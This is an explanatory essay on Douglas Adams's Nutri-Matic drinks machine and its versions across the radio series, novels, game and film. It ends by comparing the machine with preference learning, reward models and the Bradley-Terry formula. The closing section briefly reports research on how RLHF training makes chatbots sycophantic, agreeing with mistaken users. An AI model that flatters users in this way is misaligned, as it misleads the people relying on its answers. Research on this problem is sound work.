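# Douglas Adams's Nutri-Matic drinks machine and machines that misread human wants

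## Douglas Adams, the Nutri-Matic and the company that makes it

The Nutri-Matic Drinks Synthesizer is a fictional drinks machine in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the comic science-fiction series by the English writer Douglas Adams (1952–2001). It examines whoever presses its button and works out what that person ought to enjoy, but it always fills a plastic cup with a liquid "almost, but not quite, entirely unlike tea". Some versions spell the name Nutrimatic or shorten it to Nutrimat. The machine is a small part of a large and untidy body of work, and readers need to know some of that work to follow the joke.

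### Adams and his story

Adams came to science fiction from comedy. He wrote for the Footlights, the student revue at Cambridge, and then worked on the fringes of Monty Python until the work ran out. He told Shircore in 1979, in *Douglas Adams*, that at 24 he had decided he was "totally washed up" and not a writer. May, who interviewed him for the music paper *NME* in 1982, writes in *Douglas Adams* (2005) that he was still broke and overdrawn when he wrote *Hitchhiker's*. Adams told May that calling his work science fiction was true in a way but missed the point, rather like saying the Pythons made historical films.

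*Hitchhiker's* began as a radio comedy. BBC Radio 4 broadcast the first six episodes weekly from 8 March 1978. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Hitch Hiker's Guide to the Galaxy, The*, these episodes were the first radio show to be nominated for a Hugo, one of the main awards in science fiction. Novels, records, stage shows, a television series, a computer game and eventually a film followed.

The hero is Arthur Dent, an Englishman in a dressing gown. On the day the local council comes to knock down his house for a bypass, the Vogons, ill-tempered alien bureaucrats, demolish the Earth to build their own. Arthur's friend Ford Prefect turns out to be an alien researcher for the *Guide* of the title, an electronic travel guide to the galaxy. He gets Arthur off the Earth in time, and the two end up on the Heart of Gold, a revolutionary starship that Zaphod Beeblebrox, the President of the Galaxy,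 stole when he was supposed to be launching it. The ship also carries Trillian, the only other human survivor, and Marvin, a robot with an enormous brain and severe depression.

Adams was proud of Eddie, the relentlessly cheerful shipboard computer, and told Shircore, "I like the Eddie bits." Over the first radio series, Eddie goes from gushing friendliness to something close to a breakdown as the ship heads towards destruction.

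In Adams's story, the Earth was a computer. An earlier machine, Deep Thought, had spent seven and a half million years finding the answer to the Ultimate Question of Life, the Universe and Everything, and had announced that it was forty-two. Nobody knew what the question was, so Deep Thought's builders commissioned the Earth to find out, and the Vogons destroyed it just before it finished. In the second novel, *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, psychiatrists who fear for the future of their profession are paying a Vogon captain to finish the job by killing the last two humans. While his ship creeps up on the Heart of Gold, Arthur leaves his cabin to look for a cup of tea. The Nutri-Matic is the only source of hot drinks on board, and his attempt to explain tea to it soon ties up the computer that the crew needs to escape.

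### One machine, several versions

Adams rewrote the story for each medium, and the versions contradict one another. In the summer of 1979, with the first novel unfinished and a second radio series in preparation, he told Shircore that the story was developing differently in each medium and that the plots might end up far apart. At the time, he usually created the material for the radio show first and then made sense of it as a book.

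The Nutri-Matic seems to have travelled the other way. It appears in the first novel, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which Pan Books published on 12 October 1979. The novel contains the best-known description of how the machine works, which Quotewise reproduces. In it, the machine inspects the drinker's taste buds and metabolism and sends test signals to the taste centres of the brain.

The BBC then broadcast five new radio episodes on consecutive days, from 21 to 25 January 1980. Adams called his episodes "Fits", after the sections of Lewis Carroll's poem *The Hunting of the Snark*, and the Nutri-Matic appears in Fit the Ninth. British Comedy Guide's *Schedule Wednesday 23rd January 1980* (1980) lists Fit the Tenth for that Wednesday, so Fit the Ninth aired on Tuesday 22 January.

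The second novel, *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, came out in Britain in October 1980. In it, Arthur argues with the machine at length. Most people who remember him lecturing it about India and silver teapots are thinking of this version.

Four years later the machine appeared in a computer game. Infocom, an American company, made text adventures, in which the player reads a description of a scene and types what to do next. Adams wrote the *Hitchhiker's* game with one of its designers, Steve Meretzky. 50 Years of Text Games' *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* gives its release as October 1984 and quotes Adams on how freely he treated the novel. He said it had become "a bank of ideas", which he searched for odd lines that led nowhere. This approach gave tea a prominent part in the game. The player starts with an inventory of a splitting headache and "no tea", and no action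 scores more points than drinking a cup of tea.

The last main version is the 2005 film, written by Adams and Karey Kirkpatrick and released four years after Adams died. It also has a drinks machine, though nobody names it.

The first novel describes how the Nutri-Matic measures people, and the second describes what happens when somebody tries to correct it, so an argument about the machine depends on which novel it draws on.

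### The Sirius Cybernetics Corporation

The manufacturer is the Sirius Cybernetics Corporation, which also makes much of the other talking equipment in the series. The company builds a temperament into each of its products, an innovation called "Genuine People Personalities". Marvin, a prototype, is despairing, and the ship's automatic doors are smug. The Nutri-Matic has the manner of a salesman. When Arthur tells it the drink is filthy, it burbles about nutrition and pleasure and suggests that he share the drink with his friends.

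It also often says "Share and Enjoy". Adams describes this as the motto of the company's Complaints division, which is so big that it takes up the main continents of three planets. No other division has reliably made money of late. The motto once stood beside the Complaints Department's spaceport in illuminated letters three miles high. The letters were so heavy that the ground gave way, and they fell through the offices of many young complaints executives. The top halves still stick out, and in the local language they now read "Go stick your head in a pig".

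Most of this is there because it is funny, but the detail about profits also matters. Adams never explains how a complaints department makes money. If it does, though, the company loses nothing, and may even profit, when a customer throws away six cups of the liquid and complains about each one. Nobody at the Corporation has much reason to find out what Arthur wanted to drink, and any account that treats the Nutri-Matic purely as an engineering failure leaves out the company's incentives.

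Adams returned to the company in the fourth novel, *So Long, and Thanks for All the Fish* (1984), where he quotes the *Guide*'s entry on its products. The entry contains what is probably his most useful remark about design, that the products' superficial design flaws hide their fundamental ones. Owners feel such a sense of achievement at getting a product to work at all that they don't notice how useless it is. Coffee (2001) retold the joke in *Godspeed From the Galaxy*, a short tribute in the technology magazine *eWEEK*, for readers who bought and ran computer systems, and wondered whether Adams had been writing fiction after all.

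The remark fits the Nutri-Matic less well than one might expect, because the machine is very easy to operate. Arthur asks for a drink and promptly gets one. The flaw is fundamental, and he notices it at the first sip. The remark better fits another Sirius Cybernetics dispenser, which appears in the 1984 game and supplies babel fish, small creatures that translate alien languages for whoever puts one in his ear. When the player presses the button, a fish shoots out, sails across the room and disappears through a hole in the wall. If the player blocks the hole with a dressing gown, the fish slides down a drain instead. The full solution also requires a towel and a pile of junk mail, and it defeated so many players that Infocom, as 50 Years of Text Games recounts, sold T-shirts reading "I got the Babel Fish". Solving the puzzle gives players the sense of achievement Adams had in mind, although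 the fish is also useful.

### What Adams said about computers

When Adams invented the Nutri-Matic, he did not like computers, which he knew mainly as a customer. He once complained that dealing with the American Express computer over a change-of-address form was "beyond Kafka's worst paranoid nightmares". The grievance later became his second Infocom game, *Bureaucracy* (1987), in which the player struggles to get an organisation to accept that he has moved house. Arthur's efforts to get one simple fact into a drinks machine may reflect the same grievance. But Adams did not make that connection in the remark about American Express, which is undated, so it can't show what he was thinking about in 1979.

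His attitude changed in the early 1980s, when he spent a year in Hollywood trying to write a *Hitchhiker's* screenplay, bought a computer there, and soon began teaching himself to program. 50 Years of Text Games attributes the change to his owning the computer, which let him approach it on his own terms, without an authority imposing it on him. Adams's explanation, in The Independent, had more to do with temperament. He had always liked taking things apart to see how they worked, programming suited that, and he "just became obsessed". When he died, The Christian Science Monitor's *Douglas Adams and The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Future* described him as one of technology's great evangelists and the owner of the first Macintosh in England. The two novels with the Nutri-Matic in them predate this change. By the time he worked on the game, which jokes about machines that fail to understand plain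 English, he had begun to see why they fail.

A few of Adams's remarks in interviews of the period bear indirectly on the machine. In 1979 he told Shircore that he disliked broadcasters' attitude of "This is what people like, therefore this is what we'll do", and called it patronizing. He wanted to write what he himself would be delighted to hear, and to trust that other people were much the same. He was talking about radio comedy, but he was also objecting to supplying people according to a theory of their tastes, a few months before the first Nutri-Matic scene appeared in print.

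Adams also told May a story about a job he once had as a bodyguard to an Arab royal family. Some of them went down to the restaurant at the Dorchester, a grand London hotel, looked at the menu and said "We'll have it", meaning all of it. The kitchen sent out a thousand pounds' worth of food. The family tried a little of everything, went back upstairs and sent a servant out for a sackful of Wimpy hamburgers, which were what they really liked. Adams told this as an anecdote about the very rich, but he clearly enjoyed the contrast between everything a person could be given and the one cheap thing they wanted. Arthur is in a similar position on the Heart of Gold.

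Adams seems to have left no explanation of the Nutri-Matic itself. The 1979 interview dealt with a radio series that did not yet include the machine. In 1982 he told May that he had modelled Marvin on Andrew Marshall, a fellow comedy writer, but the drinks machine did not come up. Perkins, the producer, edited the radio scripts for publication in 1985 with added commentary, some of it by Adams. The Register (2020) quotes his note on Fit the Twelfth, which is about leaving the ending open for a third series that he never wrote. He did give May a general account of his method. He said he was a terrible worrier, and he justified it by suggesting that "underlying everyday events there are appalling explanations". That method could apply to the Nutri-Matic, since a bad cup of tea from a machine is an everyday event.

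### The later comparison with preference learning

Preference learning means using people's choices, ratings or words to build a model of what they want, then using that model to decide what to give them. A video service does this when it uses the films a viewer has finished to pick the next one. Such systems usually rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what someone wants, such as hours of viewing in place of enjoyment. The proxy and what the person wants often rise together, but problems arise when they don't.

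Later readers made the comparison, and it is easy to see why, since the Nutri-Matic measures a person and serves a drink based on the results. Adams himself was writing comedy about products and the companies that sell them, and Coffee read the Sirius Cybernetics jokes that way in 2001. 50 Years of Text Games reads the series in much the same way, as satire on what big business and bloated bureaucracies do with technology.

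At the end of his life, Adams came close to supplying a real service that tried to work out what people wanted. He had started h2g2, an online guide to life on Earth written by its users and named after the initials of *Hitchhiker's*. *Hitch-hiker's Guide to the Galaxy comes true*, an article from 2001, describes the h2g2 mobile division's plans for a service that would learn its users' likes and dislikes, find out with their permission where they were, and send them information to suit.

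## How the machine reads its user and why the drink is wrong

Adams describes the Nutri-Matic's scan in one sentence of the first novel. When someone presses the Drink button, the machine scans their taste buds, metabolism and brain to see "what was likely to go down well".

The passage mentions only that one button. Arthur has no obvious way to ask for tea, so the machine can learn about him only from his body.

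### What the scan could find out

Taste buds respond to sweet, sour, salty, bitter and savoury. People differ in how strongly they taste each of these, so a detailed examination of the taste buds might show that a drinker finds bitterness overpowering. That would be useful to know before making tea, but many people who taste bitterness keenly drink strong tea every day. They grew up with it or came to like it, and the examination wouldn't reveal that history. It would also miss most of the flavour, since people tell one tea from another largely by smell.

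The machine analyses the metabolism by spectroscopy, which identifies substances from the light they absorb or give off. The results might show that Arthur was short of water or sugar, or that he had gone a day without caffeine. Tea is a poor way of meeting most such bodily needs, since it is nearly all water, with a little caffeine and perhaps some milk. A machine that went by the chemistry alone could reasonably make something more nourishing.

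The test signals to the brain's taste centres are a better idea, because the machine sets off a taste in Arthur's head and observes his reaction before it makes anything. In principle it could discover that he likes tea without his saying a word, but only if tea were among the tastes it tried. Even then, it could predict only what he would enjoy, which might include many drinks he doesn't want now, just as a man can be very fond of curry and not want one at breakfast.

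Adams then writes that nobody quite knew why the machine did this analysis, because it "invariably" delivered a liquid that was almost, but not quite, entirely unlike tea. Shmoop's *Science Quotes in The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* points out that he sets this up carefully, with one long and very scientific sentence listing everything the machine does, and concludes that the analysis seems to be just for show.

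### Six cups

In the second novel, Adams replaces the description of the scan with a sales claim. The machine "claimed to produce" the widest possible range of drinks, matched to the tastes and metabolism of whoever cared to use it. It also talks, whereas in the 1979 passage it fills a cup silently. The radio version came in between, and the machine needed a voice there. The cast list in douglasadams.eu's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy Original Radio Series* credits Leueen Willoughby as the Nutrimat Machine in the ninth episode.

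The machine can talk, so presumably it can also listen, and Arthur tells it he wants tea. It replies with the company slogan, "Share and Enjoy", and gives him more of the same liquid. By the time he starts to argue, he has thrown away six cups. A waiter who saw a customer pour away the same drink six times would at least try bringing a different one. This machine never does, although the 1979 version experimented on the drinker's brain before serving him.

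Arthur reasonably asks why the machine keeps giving him this drink if it can synthesize any drink in existence. The nearest he gets to an explanation is "Nutrition and pleasurable sense data." Bertrand Russell and other philosophers used "sense data" for what a person is directly aware of in perception, such as a patch of colour or a taste, before drawing any conclusion about the object behind it. Arthur is the best authority on his own sense data, and he reports at once that the drink tastes filthy.

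After Arthur says he didn't enjoy the drink, the machine suggests that he share it with his friends if he has enjoyed it. The "if" means that the machine doesn't strictly claim he enjoyed it, but it carries on as though he had said so. It seems to have a reply ready only for satisfied customers, so it gives the same reply to a complaint.

Arthur says that he wants to keep his friends, and begins another sentence with "That drink". The machine interrupts and finishes the sentence for him, saying sweetly that the drink was "individually tailored to meet your personal requirements for nutrition and pleasure". So it can follow what he is talking about, at least well enough to interrupt. If the tailoring proves that the drink is right, as the machine's defence implies, a customer who dislikes it must be wrong about what he wants, and no complaint can count against the drink.

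Arthur argues that if the drink suits him perfectly and is also disgusting, he must be "a masochist on a diet". The machine answers this decent argument with its slogan. When he tells it to shut up, it asks, "Will that be all?", as a shop assistant might at the end of a sale. He says yes, then decides not to give up. If he had stopped at yes, the exchange would have ended, and nothing in the machine's replies suggests that it would have counted the six cups as a failure.

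### Two explanations of the fault

There are at least two possible explanations for the machine's failure. The scan may work, but its results may never reach the part that makes the drink. Or the results may get through, and the machine may use them to optimize for nutrition and pleasure instead of making the tea Arthur asked for. Reconnecting the scan would fix only the first problem.

The best evidence for a disconnected scan is inconclusive. Adams uses the word "invariably" in both novels, which suggests that the measurements don't affect the drink. However, Arthur's taste buds and metabolism hardly change between the first cup and the sixth, so a working, connected scan might well prescribe him the same drink six times. The description of the liquid is also loose, since gravy and lemonade are both almost entirely unlike tea. The machine could make a different drink for every passenger,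 and each one could still fit the description.

Another character's description of the drink would settle the matter, but nobody except Arthur drinks from the machine in either scene. In the 1980 novel, "invariably" comes straight after the promise about "whoever cared to use it", which suggests that other people had been getting the liquid too. That supports the case for a disconnected scan, but it also fits a machine that can make only one drink.

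The main evidence that the machine has the wrong goal is what it says. It defends the drink twice by naming nutrition and pleasure, and both times it fails to mention the tea Arthur asked for. An easily missed detail in the first novel gives a little more support. Arthur drinks his cupful and finds it reviving, so the drink does something for a man in shock the day after he lost his planet, even if it is nothing like what he would have chosen.

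A machine that aimed at both nutrition and pleasure, and was any good at it, wouldn't produce something filthy. This explanation works only if the machine gives nutrition more weight than pleasure, or if the signals to the taste centres give a false reading of what Arthur will enjoy. Either is possible, but Adams mentions neither. The Nutri-Matic's own claims are also weak evidence, because it talks like a salesman, and a machine with a disconnected scan and a recorded sales pitch could say the same things about individual tailoring.

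On its own, the 1979 passage fits a disconnected scan better, because the joke is that the measuring makes no difference. The 1980 dialogue leans towards a wrong goal, since the machine now has a theory of what Arthur needs and defends it against him. Adams doesn't choose between them, and he didn't need to, because a joke about bad tea works without a diagnosis. Warthen, in *Brits are at their most creative when describing bad tea*, compares the passage with a scene in Patrick O'Brian's novel *The Fortune of War* in which Americans serve tea to the ship's surgeon, Stephen Maturin, and suspects that bad tea makes British writers more creative.

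The difference between the explanations is clearest if one imagines the machine repaired. Suppose the scan reached the synthesizer and the machine became superb at nutrition and pleasure. Arthur would receive the most delicious and wholesome drink of his life, and it still might not be tea. He would probably complain less, but it is harder to say whether he would have any right to complain. The question never comes up in the scene, because the drink he gets there is so nasty that his complaint is plainly justified.

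### Lifts, doors, a liner and a software agent

Adams invented other machines that serve people badly, but for different reasons. The lifts in *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, also made by the Sirius Cybernetics Corporation, know what people want far better than the Nutri-Matic does. They can see dimly into the immediate future, so a lift can be waiting at the right floor before the passenger knows he needs it. But the lifts are intelligent, and going up and down all day frustrates them, so they try going sideways, demand a part in the decision-making, and end up sulking in basements.

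Zaphod meets a lift that is still working. In an excerpt on Goodreads, he asks it to go up, and it remarks hopefully that down is very nice. When he insists, it asks whether he has considered all the possibilities that down might offer him. The lift has understood his request but is trying to talk him into a different one. It eventually admits that it is afraid of the future it can see. Soon afterwards, fighters from a planet called the Frogstar attack the building. Zaphod would have been safer going down, and the lift would have served him better by telling him why instead of promoting the lower floors.

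The doors on the Heart of Gold hardly ever go wrong. Marvin, mimicking the sales brochure with loathing, explains in the first novel that "It is their pleasure to open for you", and that they close again with the satisfaction of a job well done. They enjoy opening and closing wherever the passenger is going, and would be just as happy if Arthur walked in and out all afternoon for no reason. People rarely want anything from a door except that it should open, so its pleasure and their convenience coincide, and the only drawback is having to listen to it. A drinks machine that took the same satisfaction in each cup it served would have enjoyed serving Arthur even though the drink was wrong.

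The passenger liner that Zaphod finds later in *Restaurant* is much more sinister. It has stood at a ruined spaceport for 900 years with its passengers on board, waiting for a supply of lemon-soaked paper napkins. The autopilot keeps the passengers in suspended animation for their comfort and wakes them, screaming, once a year for coffee and biscuits. Zaphod protests that the civilisation outside has collapsed and no napkins are coming. The autopilot replies that other civilisations will probably arise and that "There will one day be lemon-soaked paper napkins." It tells him there will be a short delay until then and asks him to return to his seat.

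The autopilot takes in what Zaphod says about the wasteland outside and fits it into its plan, which the Nutri-Matic doesn't do when told "It tastes filthy". Its mistake is to give up the journey for the sake of napkins that were meant to make the journey more pleasant. The passengers presumably do like napkins, so better information about their tastes wouldn't get them home. Like the Nutri-Matic, the autopilot stays professionally courteous throughout, which makes it harder to argue with.

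In 1990, ten years after *Restaurant*, Adams put himself in Arthur's position in *Hyperland*, a 50-minute BBC programme about the future of interactive media. *Hyperland, a Prescient 1990 TV Show by Douglas Adams* (Kottke, 2026) describes the opening, in which Adams throws out his television because it is too linear. Tom Baker, a former star of *Doctor Who*, then appears as a software agent, a program with a personality that finds information for its user. The agent promises to do Adams's "every slightest bidding", with no job too menial. Adams first mistakes him for an agent who works on commission and asks whether he wants fifteen per cent (Open Culture, 2026).

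The agent asks whether there is anything he can do for Mr Adams, sir, and Adams replies that he can "stop being so obsequious for a start". The system then gives Adams a way to change it, which the Nutri-Matic never gives Arthur. A control panel appears around the agent. Things That Caught My Attention's *Episode Twenty Three* (2014), a detailed commentary on the programme, describes a slider on the panel that runs from curt to servile, and settings for dress and even species. The software first crashes at about this point, with a promise that the next version will be more reliable.

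The slider changes the agent's manner, but he stays eager at any setting. He lines up things that Adams might want to see next, and says he likes to arrange "meaningful coincidences". When Adams mentions the novelist Kurt Vonnegut, the agent correctly guesses that he means Vonnegut's theory that stories have shapes, and starts explaining it before Adams has finished the question. Open Culture finds the moment almost realistic by 2026 standards. Things That Caught My Attention found it irritating in 2014, because the agent seemed so keen to teach that Adams couldn't get a word in. Adams wrote the script, so he presumably meant the agent to be a little tiresome even when correct.

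The agent does let the user choose, though. When Adams asks about the Atlantic, the agent shows him moving icons for ecology, oceanography, shipping, literature and a live feed instead of trying to work out which would suit him, and Adams taps the live feed. The Nutri-Matic could examine Arthur's taste buds, metabolism and brain, but it never offered him a list of drinks.

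## Arthur's explanation of tea and the computer that stops answering

After throwing away six cups, Arthur tells the Nutri-Matic to keep quiet and listen, then sits down and explains tea to it from the beginning. Adams only summarizes the lecture, which covers India, China and Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), broad leaves drying in the sun, silver teapots, summer afternoons on the lawn, and putting the milk in before the tea so that the milk doesn't scald. Arthur even includes a brief history of the East India Company, which shipped tea from China to Britain and ended up ruling much of India.

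The speech is a poor set of instructions, although later readers have compared it with prompt engineering, the careful wording of requests to an AI system. Judging by Adams's summary, Arthur never explains how many leaves to use, how hot the water should be or how long to wait. His one practical tip is about the milk, and British tea drinkers have never agreed about that. He seems to be describing an English afternoon at least as much as a drink. He has some excuse, since he can't show the machine any real tea now that the Vogons have destroyed Earth.

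The Nutri-Matic summarizes Arthur's explanation by asking whether he wants "the taste of dried leaves boiled in water." Arthur says, "Er, yes. With milk." The machine asks whether he means something squirted out of a cow, and he supposes that he does, in a manner of speaking.

The summary is nearly right. Boiling the leaves makes tea bitter, and most people pour boiling water over them instead, but Arthur doesn't object. He also accepts the word "taste", although he asked for tea and the machine has been offering him tastes all along. The summary gives no reason for wanting tea. Described that way, tea sounds no more appetising than the liquid in the plastic cup, and for a moment the machine's bafflement seems reasonable. Cheese or honey would sound just as bad if described the same way.

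This is the first time the machine has taken in anything Arthur has told it, and its cheerful burbling stops at once. It says tersely that it will need help, and when Arthur offers his, it tells him, "You've done quite enough." Then it calls Eddie, who says "Hi there!" and listens while the Nutri-Matic explains tea. Eddie boggles, and the two link their logic circuits and lapse into what Adams calls "a grim silence".

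In the Folio Society's simplified summary of Adams's novel, Arthur asks the ship's computer for tea. In the novel's scene, he never speaks to the computer, Eddie, about it. Eddie learns about tea from a drinks machine that has only just heard of it, and nobody invites Arthur to correct the machine's account.

### Four minutes

Arthur does not know that anyone is about to attack. He sets out for his tea shortly before Ford bursts into Zaphod's cabin with the news about the Vogons. The American publisher's blurb for Adams's novel reverses this order, with the Vogons threatening annihilation before the hero decides that it is "Time for a cup of tea!" In the book, Arthur waits by the silent machine for a while, thumps it, gives up and wanders to the bridge, where he asks whether anyone has a kettle. Trillian is yelling at the computer to talk to her, Ford is thumping it, as Arthur thumped the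 Nutri-Matic, and Zaphod is kicking it.

They need Eddie because the Heart of Gold's Infinite Improbability Drive can do anything, provided that somebody knows exactly how improbable it is. Two hours earlier, Zaphod argued furiously with the computer over a trip to a restaurant and stormed off to work out the improbability factors with a pencil, but he has since run out of pencils. The ship also has a conventional photon drive, and Zaphod throws himself at its controls.

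The computer is using all its circuits to think about tea, and both drives cut out. The ship's protective force-field gets only the leftover energy, and Ford estimates that it will last four minutes.

In his lecture, Arthur never said how much the tea was worth to him. He would obviously not have traded the ship for it, and he probably wouldn't have spent much more than another quarter of an hour on it, since he had already gone to look for a kettle. Nobody thinks to mention such limits when ordering a drink. A customer who asks a waiter for tea assumes that the waiter won't burn down the restaurant to heat the water. Arthur told the machine "all I want ... is a cup of tea", which taken literally means that he has no wish to go on living. Adams doesn't say that the machine took it literally, though it behaves as if it had.

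Arthur also doesn't tell the Nutri-Matic when to stop. During its sales talk it asks, "Will that be all?", which gives him a way to end the conversation, but it stops asking once it starts work. When Arthur gives up on the tea, the two machines carry on, because nothing connects his giving up with their stopping. He thumps the Nutri-Matic before he leaves, but it makes no difference.

The remaining problem is that nothing can interrupt the work on the tea, and computers of 1980 already had a remedy for that. An interrupt is a signal that makes a processor put aside its current job and deal with something more urgent, such as a failing power supply. Operating systems could also rank jobs by priority and cut off any that ran too long. Eddie appears to have nothing of the kind, or else he gives tea a higher priority than the Vogons. A ship's computer that treated every request from a passenger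 as equally important would be dangerous even if it understood tea perfectly. A better explanation from Arthur would have helped only by getting the job done sooner.

Making Arthur's tea could also kill Ford, Trillian and Zaphod, who never asked for a drink and may not have wanted tea. The Nutri-Matic asks only Arthur what he would like, and none of the other three can call the job off.

### The séance and the silver teapot

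Zaphod holds a séance and summons the ghost of his great-grandfather, Zaphod Beeblebrox the Fourth, who is severe with him but approves of the tea-making. The ghost moves the ship out of danger and sends Zaphod to the headquarters of the *Guide*, as the first step towards finding the man who really rules the universe. Marvin goes with him, while the others stay on the Heart of Gold, which has lost its power and is hanging in a black void.

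Later they find three china cups, milk, a silver teapot of the best tea Arthur has ever tasted, and a note saying "Wait".

Arthur finally gets his tea, which changes the story a good deal, though readers who remember only the attack tend to leave it out. The tea is better than he could have expected. He had asked for one cup and gets three, which matches the number of people left on the ship. The china is a great improvement on plastic. The silver teapot matters most, because making only "the taste of dried leaves boiled in water" would not have required one. Arthur mentioned silver teapots in his lecture, but the Nutri-Matic left them out of its summary, so it seems to have taken in more of the lecture than the summary suggested.

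Adams doesn't say how the problem was solved, or where the leaves and milk came from on a ship that until then could produce neither. He also doesn't say whether the two machines finished the job on their own or had help from a ghost who had just shown that he could move a starship. The note doesn't settle this, since "Wait" could be advice about the tea, which needs a few minutes in the pot, or about being stranded in a void, where the crew could do little else.

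The scene is partly a success, because the machines eventually work out what Arthur wanted, and the lecture, with all its useless history, may well have been what they needed. But the quality of the tea doesn't excuse the way they went about making it. The crew lived to drink it only because a dead relative turned up, which nobody could have planned for. If he had stayed away and the machines had taken five minutes over the job, the ship would have been destroyed before Arthur could taste the tea.

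### Asking why instead of how

In the radio version, broadcast nine months before the novel, the computer works on a different question. Green writes in *Hitchhiker's Guide To The Galaxy*, a summary of the episode, that Arthur inadvertently sets the entire computer system to work on why he should ask for real tea instead of synthesized tea. The description on the podcast site Chartable is similar, but in it Arthur has "programmed" the computer to solve the problem, which gives him too much credit. He argues with the drinks machine, then with the floor and the ventilation system. None of them can see his point, so they bring in Eddie to find out why the human prefers boiled leaves to everything they have to offer. The summary in the broadcast archive ERA, that he "has an unpleasant cup of tea", is wrong because he hasn't had tea.

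The answer is that Arthur is an ignorant monkey who knows no better. Eddie is soon working normally again and engages the Improbability Drive just in time to get the ship out of range.

In the novel, the Nutri-Matic treats making tea as an awkward job. It may find the request disgusting, but it accepts it, and the remaining difficulty is how to make the tea. The joke is that a ship that can do practically anything needs all its computing power to do what Arthur used to do half asleep in his kitchen.

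In the radio version, the machines don't accept Arthur's request. They believe they have made him something better than tea, so they treat his refusal as a puzzle about him. This joke is about condescension, and it is crueller because, after all that thinking, the computer concludes that something is wrong with the customer rather than the company's product. Arthur doesn't get any tea either, since even a complete explanation of why the English drink it, including habit, caffeine, the weather and the empire, would not produce a cup.

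In ordinary life, people can easily have one kind of understanding without the other. Plenty of people who can't stand coffee know how to make excellent coffee for their guests without having any idea why anyone enjoys it.

Even so, "why" is a sensible question for a machine to ask, but the radio computer settles for a bad answer. Cocoa will do if Arthur wants tea because he is cold, but not if he wants it because his home no longer exists. In that case, the pot and the milk may matter more to him than the exact flavour. A good answer would show which parts of the request were essential and which substitutes he would accept. "Ignorant monkey" doesn't show this, because it would explain a request for cocoa or a sandwich equally well. It also gives the machines a reason to ignore whatever he asks for next.

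The crew is also in more immediate danger in the novel while the computer thinks. Green notes that in the radio version the Vogons seem to be holding back. They do so because Gag Halfrunt, the psychiatrist who hired them, also treats Zaphod and wants time to collect the fees Zaphod still owes him. In the novel, Halfrunt is briefly sorry to lose such a profitable client, then tells the captain to destroy the ship immediately.

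In the novel, Arthur persuades the machine to make tea and gets a silver teapot, but in the radio series he gets no teapot. In the next radio episode, he falls out of what he takes to be a cave, miles above the planet Brontitall, and lands on a passing bird. The cave is actually a mile-long marble cup, part of a statue called "Arthur Dent Throwing the Nutrimatic Cup". The planet's inhabitants put up the statue in his honour because his argument with the machine had inspired them to get rid of their robots.

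### The film and the game

The 2005 film drops the crisis. Its drinks machine doesn't disable the ship, so a bad drink there is only a bad drink.

The 1984 game goes furthest from the novel, because the player has to repair the machine's hardware instead of lecturing it about India as Arthur does. UHS's *The Hitch-Hiker's Guide to the Galaxy. Hints*, a set of graded hints for players who are stuck, opens with the clue "The Nutrimat doesn't seem that smart all by itself". The machine needs an interface card, which is near the Bugblatter Beast, a monster on another planet. The player opens a panel on the machine, takes out the circuit board, puts in the card and presses the pad, and the tea will then be ready in "a few interesting minutes".

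Tea also helps the Heart of Gold in the game, whereas in the novel Arthur's desire for it nearly destroys the ship. The ship's Improbability Drive runs on Brownian motion, the random jostling of tiny particles in a liquid. The machine's usual tea substitute is enough for short trips into other people's pasts, but only real tea is powerful enough to get the ship to Magrathea, the planet the crew is looking for.

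The "no tea" that the player carries at the start is a kind of object. 50 Years of Text Games explains that the player drops the no tea when picking up the tea, and takes it back when putting the tea down. A player who has no tea cannot drop the no tea, because common sense forbids it. To get around this, the player travels into Arthur's brain and removes a black particle labelled as his common sense. Arthur can then hold tea and no tea at the same time.

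Arthur needs to have tea and no tea at once, because the door to Marvin's room won't open until he gives it some tiny example of his intelligence. Maher (2013), in *Hitchhiking the Galaxy Infocom-Style*, shows that the player is supposed to work this out from the *Guide*'s entry on intelligence. The entry gives a definition from the Sirius Cybernetics Corporation's android manuals, which say intelligence is the ability to reconcile totally contradictory situations "without going completely bonkers". When Arthur presents both tea and no tea, the door is almost speechless with admiration, apologises and calls him a heavy-duty philosopher. Maher isn't sure the leap required of the player is quite fair, but wouldn't want to be without the puzzle.

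The drinks machine in the novel does fairly well by the Corporation's definition. Through several cups, it insisted that the liquid was exactly what Arthur required while he called it filthy, and it showed no sign of strain. It needed help only when it tried to make the tea he had asked for.

Drinking the tea earns 100 of the game's 400 points. 50 Years of Text Games traces this to an early idea of Adams's that players should score for enjoying things instead of for collecting treasure. Part of that idea survives in an earlier scene, in which a Vogon captain reads his poetry aloud and stops after one verse if Arthur doesn't appear to like it. Arthur goes out of the airlock either way, and the Heart of Gold picks him up, but Maher explains that the player needs a second verse to get an essential device on the Vogon ship. To hear it, the player types "enjoy poetry", and Arthur grits his teeth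 and does so.

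## How real systems learn preferences and how far the comparison holds

In Adams's game, the Vogon captain reads a second verse if Arthur appears to enjoy the first, so the player makes Arthur pretend. Companies that build AI assistants are in a position similar to the captain's. They can record which answer a person chose or gave a thumbs-up, but they can't see whether the answer helped them.

### Scoring drinks

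One common way to train an AI system on what people want starts with comparisons. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many of these choices and use them to train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score. They adjust the reward model until its scores predict people's choices as well as possible, then train the language model to write answers that score well. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, note that companies now also train on synthetic examples based on written principles, but human feedback still plays a central role.

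The usual link between scores and choices is a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. If r_A and r_B are the scores of A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose a reward model gives tea a score of 2 and the Nutri-Matic's liquid a score of 0. The predicted probability that someone chooses tea is 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 88 times in 100. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 100 would give the same prediction. The other twelve choices might come from people who like the liquid, or from tea drinkers who weren't paying attention, and the two scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

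Suppose that both cups come from the Nutri-Matic. They hold the same liquid, so their scores are equal and the probability is 0.5, whatever the drinker thinks of tea. Repeating the comparison with more people would reveal nothing about their taste for tea. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, make a similar point about chatbots. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the name for this kind of training.) To learn whether people prefer answers that agree with a mistaken user or answers that correct him, developers need comparisons between the two kinds.

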